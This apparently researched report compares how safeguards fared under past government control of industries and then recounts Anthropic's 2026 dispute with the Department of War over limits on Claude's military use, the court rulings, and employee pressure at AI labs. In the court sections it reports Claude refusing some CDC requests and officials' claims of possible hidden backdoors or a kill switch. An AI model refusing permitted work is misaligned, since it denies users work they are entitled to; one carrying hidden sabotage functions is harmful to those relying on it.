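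Private contractors did most of the work on American nuclear weapons. Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Each contractor's board could decline the work but had no say over how many bombs the country built. Du Pont ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state and asked to leave after the war. General Electric replaced it in 1946 and kept the reactors running.

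Contractors' employees weren't federal civil servants, but the AEC decided who could work on secret projects. Manhattan Project scientists had petitioned the president in 1945 about the use of the bomb, and under the new system a scientist who angered officials could lose access to the work. The AEC withdrew J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after a hearing that focused on his past communist associations and his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 it had also told General Electric not to recognise a union at a nuclear laboratory in New York because it suspected the union's leaders of communist ties.

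Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about weapons and nuclear production was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even if no official had classified it. Some secrecy protected officials more than the country. In a 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The experiments included injecting hospital patients with plutonium, and most of the public learned about them only in the 1990s.

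Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee all this. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. Most joint committees only study a subject, but this one could send bills to both chambers. The act required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed", so members didn't have to guess what to ask for, as people who file public-records requests do.

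The committee did use its access. In 1949 it held weeks of hearings on a Republican senator's charge that the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, was guilty of "incredible mismanagement". The majority cleared him. But the committee's members generally wanted more bombs and reactors sooner, and several pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Other members of Congress knew much less and tended to defer to them. The committee would probably have noticed if an AEC chairman had hidden a weapons programme, but its members were unlikely to object to the programme itself. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

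Private ownership arrived in stages. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors if they obtained a licence. Licensing brought inspections and gave affected people the right to ask for a hearing. The government owned the fuel until 1964 and still owns the weapons. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, because companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit. The cap took away part of the public's right to compensation. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided those jobs between two agencies in 1974.

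### Conrail, 1976 to 1987

Penn Central, then the largest railroad in the northeastern United States, went bankrupt in 1970, and several neighbouring railroads were failing too. Congress created a new company, Conrail, which took over their lines in April 1976. The law declared that Conrail was a for-profit corporation and not a federal agency, but the government chose most of the board as long as it supplied most of the money.

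Conrail's employees stayed under the Railway Labor Act, which also covered workers at private railroads, and they kept the right to strike, which federal employees don't have. Congress had also promised many of them income protection if they lost their jobs. This was very expensive, and in 1981 Congress replaced it with more limited payments. The workforce fell from nearly 100,000 in 1976 to below 40,000 a decade later. The right to bargain lasted through both changes of ownership because it was in a general law about railroads, while the income guarantee, which was specific to Conrail, lasted about five years.

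A dedicated public overseer, the United States Railway Association, monitored Conrail's finances and reported to Congress. Conrail also needed about $7 billion in federal money, so its managers had to keep explaining themselves to legislators.

In 1985 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, chose Norfolk Southern, a competitor, to buy Conrail. Conrail's chief executive, Stanley Crane, campaigned openly against the plan and argued for selling shares to the public, and Congress took his side. The head of Fannie Mae would probably lose the job for openly opposing a government sale plan in 2026. Crane had a profitable company, a receptive Congress and no conservator above him.

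The government sold its 85 per cent stake in Conrail in March 1987 for about $1.65 billion, and employees held the rest. The law on the sale temporarily limited how much of Conrail any one investor could own and required the company to keep investing in its lines. Congress also closed the Railway Association. Conrail then answered to shareholders, securities regulators and the ICC, like other large railroads. Ten years later, when the ownership limits had expired, two competitors, Norfolk Southern and CSX, bought Conrail and divided most of it between them.

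### Which checks lapsed and which returned

| Case | Directors under state control | Staff's rights | Public oversight | After the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Serve the conservator | Private employment, with no added protection | Inspector general and Congress, with courts largely barred | No return yet |
| Railroads | Keep the companies' finances but not the trains | Stronger unions, by federal order | Weaker federal and state rate regulators | Same owners, stronger regulator, weaker unions |
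| Atomic energy | Contractors' boards can only decline the work | Dependent on security clearance | Joint Committee | Licences and hearings for reactors, but weapons stay with the state |
| Conrail | Mostly government choices | Ordinary railroad labour law | Railway Association and Congress | New shareholders, no special overseer |

Directors' power to refuse disappeared faster than any other safeguard, since a statute or proclamation could transfer control in a day, and it returned more slowly. Of the four cases, only the railroads went back to their old owners and boards, largely because the Federal Control Act had left the companies in existence. Suspending a safeguard is much less damaging than abolishing it. If a law let the government run an AI laboratory while the laboratory's benefit trust continued to meet, there would still be a body to which the government could return control.

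The method of taking control also matters. During the financial crisis, the US government took majority stakes in General Motors and the insurer AIG without using a conservatorship. It forced out General Motors' chief executive before the company went through bankruptcy in 2009. It then held 61 per cent of the stock and said it would vote only on major questions, such as choosing directors. For AIG, it put the controlling votes in a trust with three independent trustees. The trust somewhat resembled Anthropic's, but its beneficiary was the US Treasury. The government had sold its shares in AIG by the end of 2012 and in General Motors by the end of 2013, and both companies kept ordinary boards throughout.

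Starr International, the company of AIG's former chief executive, sued the government over the terms of AIG's rescue and invited AIG to join the suit. AIG's board declined in January 2013. A judge later found that the government had acted unlawfully but awarded no money, and in 2017 an appeals court held that the claim belonged to AIG, so Starr couldn't bring it. If a board decides not to sue after a takeover, shareholders may therefore be unable to sue in its place.

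New public checks came from Congress, usually because it was already supplying money or writing a new law. Congress created the Joint Committee, the Railway Association, and a special inspector general for the 2008 bank and car rescues in this way. The FHFA is the worrying exception, because it doesn't need to ask Congress for money and the law prevents most judges from intervening.

Whether a company had to open its records to the public depended more on its legal form than on who controlled it. The Freedom of Information Act dates from 1966, so the early railroads and the first years of the AEC offer no evidence of how it worked. In 1976 an appeals court held that the act covered Freddie Mac, whose board then consisted of federal officials. Congress reorganised Freddie Mac in 1989 so that shareholders elected most of the directors, which removed the reason for covering it. The conservatorship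 restored federal control in 2008 but didn't restore public access to the company's own files. Congress can avoid this gap by stating explicitly that the act applies, as it has for Amtrak in any year when the railway receives a federal subsidy.

At the uranium enricher USEC, safety duties outlasted privatization. USEC began as a government corporation in 1993, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission started regulating its two plants in 1997. When the government sold USEC to the public in July 1998, the company stopped being a government corporation under the open-records law, but the safety rules and inspections continued because they applied to anyone who enriched uranium.

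USEC also shows how a promise made at a sale can fail. The company agreed with the Treasury to run both plants until 2005, with exceptions that included its credit rating falling below investment grade. That happened in 2000, and USEC stopped enriching uranium at its Ohio plant the next year.

Britain kept more control over Rolls-Royce. The government nationalised the engine maker in 1971, after the cost of a new jet engine had ruined it. It sold the company in 1987 but kept a golden share, which still lets ministers block changes to the company's rules on foreign ownership and the sale of important businesses. The share protects the state's interest in a defence supplier, but not employees or the public's access to records. A government selling an AI company would probably protect its own interests in a similar way, and safeguards for other people would depend on someone else insisting on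 them.

### How far the comparison goes

Eight cases, four main and four contrasting, are too few to support a statistical conclusion. They are also well known and were chosen after their outcomes were clear, and seven of them concern one country. Takeovers that officials considered and dropped could suggest different conclusions.

The government's motives differed too. It took over Fannie Mae, Conrail, General Motors and AIG because they were failing, and in most of these cases politicians were eager to sell. A frontier AI project, by contrast, might be both profitable and militarily decisive. The closest match is atomic energy, where the government let private companies own power stations but kept control of nuclear weapons.

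None of these industries could replace its workers with its product. McAdoo had to bargain with railroad workers because the trains wouldn't run without them. When the Trump administration dismissed a dozen Fannie Mae officials in August 2026, an official attributed some of the job cuts to AI's growing capability, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026). A government running a frontier laboratory could replace many more workers with AI.

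AI models also differ from railroads because they can be copied. The US government no longer had the railroads after Wilson returned them to their owners in 1920, but a government that returned an AI company to its owners could keep a copy of the model.

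## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

In those earlier takeovers, companies argued with the government mainly about money and management. In 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War (the Defense Department's name since September 2025) fought over whether a supplier may restrict how a government uses its product. No other AI company has publicly kept such a restriction after a government threatened to punish it, so this dispute is the only real test so far of supplier restrictions as a safeguard.

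### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and the facts it sets out are mostly undisputed. The department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

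Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. Officials didn't describe the limits as a security risk at the time.

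In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

Dario Amodei objected to Claude making lethal decisions alone because he thought it wasn't reliable enough, an objection that better models might eventually remove. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was never written to address, a problem that a more capable model would make worse.

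Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use term in every department contract for buying AI services.

### The ultimatum and the orders

American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, six days earlier. According to press reports that Anthropic filed in court, the company had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about how Anthropic's technology was used in the operation. Officials took this as a warning that Anthropic might interfere with a mission. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

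Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

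Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have included work unrelated to the armed forces. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury, the Department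 of Veterans Affairs and others followed within days.

On 3 March Hegseth signed formal supply-chain designations under two laws. Such a designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems because of the risk that someone could tamper with the product. Just Security, a legal journal, found no public record of an earlier designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, but the department doesn't have to disclose whom it designates under that law. The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Officials gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

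The negotiations were still going on, though. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei on the morning of 4 March about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts

Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights litigation.

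The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March, in an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. The government appealed a week later, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a court brief. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military AI purchases during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

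Their final rulings came four weeks apart.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation | The designation and the exclusion that followed |
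| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

### The California ruling

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In a retaliation case, the company first has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

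The government's own documents helped Anthropic. Michael complained in a four-page memo that the company had been engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in a post. Michael's memo also warned that Anthropic could use hidden backdoors to disable Claude during a battle. By August the government had largely abandoned that argument. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

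The government's other actions made its stated fear of sabotage hard to believe. Officials had kept negotiating, and Trump and Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

Lin also relied on the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and a customer who depends on such a supplier has good reason to want compulsory powers. The continuing talks are harder to explain if Anthropic was a danger, because accepting a new contract clause wouldn't have made a saboteur trustworthy.

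Lin held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government damaged its business and reputation. She found no urgency that justified skipping this step. She also ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, and she found no sign in the record that officials had considered milder measures, which the law requires them to do.

Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest legal question in the case. Section 3252 lets the department keep a supplier out of certain sensitive systems, but it doesn't let the secretary forbid contractors from dealing with that supplier elsewhere. At the July hearing, a government lawyer conceded that Hegseth had no authority beyond the purchasing measures in the statute, according to legal journalist Roger Parloff's live account.

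Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But she wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. The ruling protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to sell to others, but did not entitle it to a contract on its own terms. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was likely to appeal.

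### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The wording of the 2018 law made the government's task easier because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use.

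Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that a refusal denies the user a function. He considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

He had some evidence that refusals could be a problem, since Claude had more than once declined tasks for government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests, and both courts had this example before them in some form. It is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

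Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. Katsas answered that the department can't use AI "trapped in amber", so it would need new versions of Claude, each of which Anthropic would train. The two courts differ less about the technology than they first appear to, because Lin considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the department already had, whereas Katsas also considered what the company might build into the next one. The department tests each new version before using it, which reduces that risk but can't rule out an unexpected refusal.

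The D.C. Circuit also rejected the constitutional claims. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. He also held that any error in notice was harmless, because Anthropic had received the department's supporting materials on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. The chance to respond may have been worth little, since Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" in February.

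The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed a ban across the whole government and a boycott by all military contractors, which went far beyond replacing a supplier. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion that matched the contract dispute more closely. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the same officials made both designations on the same day, largely for the same stated reasons, so it is hard to see how retaliation could have caused one and played no part in the other.

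The ruling also affects safeguards inside the model. If a company trains a model to refuse to spy on a president's opponents, officials now have a legal argument for excluding the company without showing that it intended harm. They must still find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Katsas didn't apply that requirement strictly. He accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely rather than examine each contractor's use of Claude.

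### The dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, thought the majority had misread "manipulate". In the statute, the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding an unwanted function. Henderson argued that "manipulate" should have a similar meaning and cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. In her view, Congress never meant the law to apply to "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

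She added that if the company that replaced Anthropic later wanted a restriction of its own, it would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Henderson's reading fits the statute better. Under the majority's reading, a drone maker whose software prevents take-off near civilian airports would also be manipulating a product so as to deny its function. The secretary might never act against such a company, but the definition would allow it. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older law had said "an adversary". That change shows that Congress wanted to cover more people, but not necessarily honest conduct. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

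On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

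The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and courts reject most petitions of this kind.

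### The case for the government

The department's strongest argument is that decisions about lawful military use belong to elected leaders. If a kind of surveillance is legal but dangerous, Congress can forbid it for every agency and supplier. A vendor's contract binds only one customer, and the vendor can change its policy at any time.

Military planners also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits, but only if the department called the company for permission in real time. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable. An army with five AI suppliers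 might also have to follow five different private policies.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees that invoking national security shouldn't end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao raised a related worry, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

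These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But they don't justify telling a contractor to stop using Claude for its payroll. Just Security similarly argues that judges should largely defer to the government about which tools it uses in military systems, but not about a sanction that pressures third parties to avoid a company.

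The argument from democracy also depends on who decides what is lawful. Under an any-lawful-use term, the department's own lawyers normally decide first, often in secret. If agencies may buy Americans' location records without a warrant, as government lawyers have argued, the term would let officials use a model to analyse those records for millions of people at once. Anthropic's limit might have forbidden this before Congress or a judge acted, which makes it valuable as a safeguard but is also what the department objected to.

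### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks on the night of 27 February, hours after the orders against Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, which sound similar to Anthropic's two limits. But the contract language that OpenAI published allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it had added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

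OpenAI's limit on weapons therefore depends partly on a policy that the department can rewrite. The surveillance clause is stronger, though the word "intentionally" could weaken it, since an agency might collect Americans' data while looking for something else. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei, whose company competes directly with OpenAI, dismissed the technical protections in the deal as "safety theater".

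Altman told employees that they might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another, but that they "don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript first reported by CNBC and quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*.

Less is public about the other companies. Press reports said that Elon Musk's xAI accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems in February, and that Google signed a classified agreement in April covering any lawful government purpose.

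The department could replace Anthropic fairly easily because its suppliers didn't refuse its demands together. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that American businesses now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. That risk would make a joint refusal less likely next time, because each company would worry about being the only one to keep its word.

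### What Anthropic kept and what it lost

Anthropic survived without accepting the term. It told the courts that the designations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the D.C. Circuit noted in its April order that most of the company's customers were unaffected and that there were signs it had gained from its refusal (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Anthropic listed its shares in November. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have gone bankrupt long before Lin's final ruling, which came six months after the orders.

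Anthropic may lose customers even without a formal boycott. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised military contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Lin had blocked Hegseth's order requiring them to stop, but a contractor that uses Claude for both military and other work may find it simpler to drop the model than to prove it keeps the two apart.

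The government also has powers that neither lawsuit addressed, such as the one it used to issue the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified that order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The concern may have been sincere, but the order disrupted Anthropic's commercial business, while the department's orders had mainly cost it government business.

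The contract limits failed to restrain the department. Anthropic no longer supplies Claude on those terms, and the department can use rival companies' models in any way their contracts allow. Even if the full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic, officials won't have to accept the limits again.

It is also unclear what the limits would have prevented, because nobody has shown that the department planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous killing.

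The dispute was unusual in ways that helped the company. The department had other suppliers and didn't carry out its threat to compel Anthropic. With only one capable supplier, Hegseth would have had much more reason to try compelling it.

Anthropic also won in California partly because Trump and Hegseth announced their anger on social media. A more careful official could have let the contract expire and written a memo that cited only reliability. The department would still have got rid of the limits, and Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue.

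## Employee leverage

When Google and OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, some of their employees tried to stop them. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so staff are hard to replace. Employees can also leave for a rival. California, where all three companies have their headquarters, won't enforce most agreements that forbid this, although some of DeepMind's British staff have reportedly had to wait up to a year before doing so. Employees also see things that directors and regulators don't, and can tell outsiders.

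A petition puts very little pressure on a company unless managers believe that the people who signed it will quit, work more slowly or talk to the press.

### Project Maven, 2018

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. When employees found out, more than 4,000 signed a letter saying Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it wouldn't renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms.

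Google gave up little revenue by yielding to its employees. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and the company had more than $100 billion in annual revenue. The employees changed what Google did, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work for the Pentagon, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

### OpenAI, 2023

AI employees won their biggest victory against OpenAI's board. After the directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within days.

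The staff used one safeguard, their leverage as employees, to block another, the board's power to supervise the chief executive. They had reason to object because the board had barely explained its actions. They also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion would have let many of them sell shares, and it might have fallen through without Altman. The signatures don't show which motive mattered more.

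Staff leverage protects against leaders the staff dislike. It does little to check a popular chief executive and can make one harder to remove. Anthropic's rules may give popular leaders this protection, if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the benefit trust.

### Google's classified contract, 2026

In early 2026, nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse government requests for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. OpenAI renegotiated parts of that deal, but customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so the change can't be credited to employees alone.

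Employees of Google and OpenAI also supported a rival in court. Hours after Anthropic sued the government in March, 37 of them (the count in Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*), including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief backing the company. Writing in a personal capacity, they argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Four days later they filed another brief with the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other, and there is no good way to tell whether the employees' support made any difference.

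In April, Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* counted more than 560 signatories, among them over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the total above 600. The employees warned that AI systems "can centralize power", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they also argued that Google couldn't monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so trust would be the only protection against misuse.

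The letter became public on 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

The number of signatures later rose to about 1,000, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). That is roughly one in 190 employees of Google's parent company, compared with about one in 20 in 2018. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2026 letter, which came mainly from AI researchers, whom Google would find harder to replace than most staff. Many employees also hadn't heard of the contract, because managers never clearly announced it.

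Nolan's sources give several reasons why the staff had less power this time. Years of layoffs had made people more cautious. After Maven, Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made organising harder. In February 2025 it had also dropped its public pledge on weapons and surveillance, so employees could no longer accuse managers of breaking it. Google's rivals had accepted similar terms, and the punishment of Anthropic gave managers an obvious argument for signing. By 1 May the Department of War had agreements with eight companies for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

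Some employees then left, but Google kept the contract. A Google director resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes months of private lobbying, including a lunch with Dean and a proposal, never evaluated by Google, to set limits for government contracts. The engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

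DeepMind's British staff are now seeking union recognition, a more permanent form of leverage. On 12 November two unions asked a government arbitration committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot of about 1,000 people (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). Google says that it has negotiated in good faith. Recognition would give staff a protected way to organise, but British law can force an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still refuse to discuss its dealings with the Pentagon.

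### The petition that Truman never saw

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to start work on the atomic bomb, wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan unless he had first published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, the petition asked Truman to consider the moral responsibility involved. Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed it. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer wouldn't let it circulate.

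The scientists sent the petition through official channels, as the rules required. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, and Compton passed it to the army. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held it until 1 August. It then reached the office of the secretary of war but went no further. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the army kept the petition secret for more than a decade.

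The Chicago scientists had lost every source of leverage. The army no longer needed them because the bomb was finished, no rival employer existed, and telling a newspaper would have been a crime. Even resigning did not work as a protest. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no real bomb programme, security officials made him promise not to tell his colleagues why.

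The scientists had much more success after the war, when they could speak publicly. They lobbied Congress against a bill that they thought would leave the army in charge of atomic energy, and they helped get the civilian commission created in 1946, a year after the decision that the petition concerned.

### Clearances, secrecy and strikes

Labour laws would protect staff on a modern government AI project better than they protected staff on the Manhattan Project. But the government could still control staff in the same basic way, because anyone who works on classified AI needs a security clearance, which the government can revoke.

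The main case on security clearances is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The navy denied him a clearance because of old criminal convictions and a drinking problem, and dismissed him because the job required one. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the navy had followed its procedures, but couldn't decide whether Egan deserved a clearance. The Court wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that judges should be reluctant to second-guess such decisions unless Congress says otherwise.

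Under *Egan*, officials who can't prove that a troublesome researcher did bad work can get around ordinary job protection by questioning the researcher's trustworthiness instead. Congress has since forbidden agencies to revoke clearances as punishment for lawful whistleblowing, but employees have to appeal to inspectors general and can't sue over the merits. Courts do sometimes hear constitutional claims. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked President Trump's revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers.

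Losing a security clearance also harms an employee more in a state-owned project. A Google engineer who loses one can go back to working on Gemini for ordinary customers, but an engineer at a fully classified laboratory would have no work left there.

Secrecy law still restricts people after they leave their jobs. Under the Espionage Act, giving defence information to someone not entitled to receive it can bring ten years in prison for each offence, and courts haven't accepted the public interest as a defence. Reality Winner, a contractor who sent a news site one secret report on Russian election hacking, was sentenced to more than five years in 2018. A company's threats are milder. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's former rules put nearly $2 million of Daniel Kokotajlo's shares at risk when he wouldn't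 sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A researcher with classified information can't rely on press coverage in the same way.

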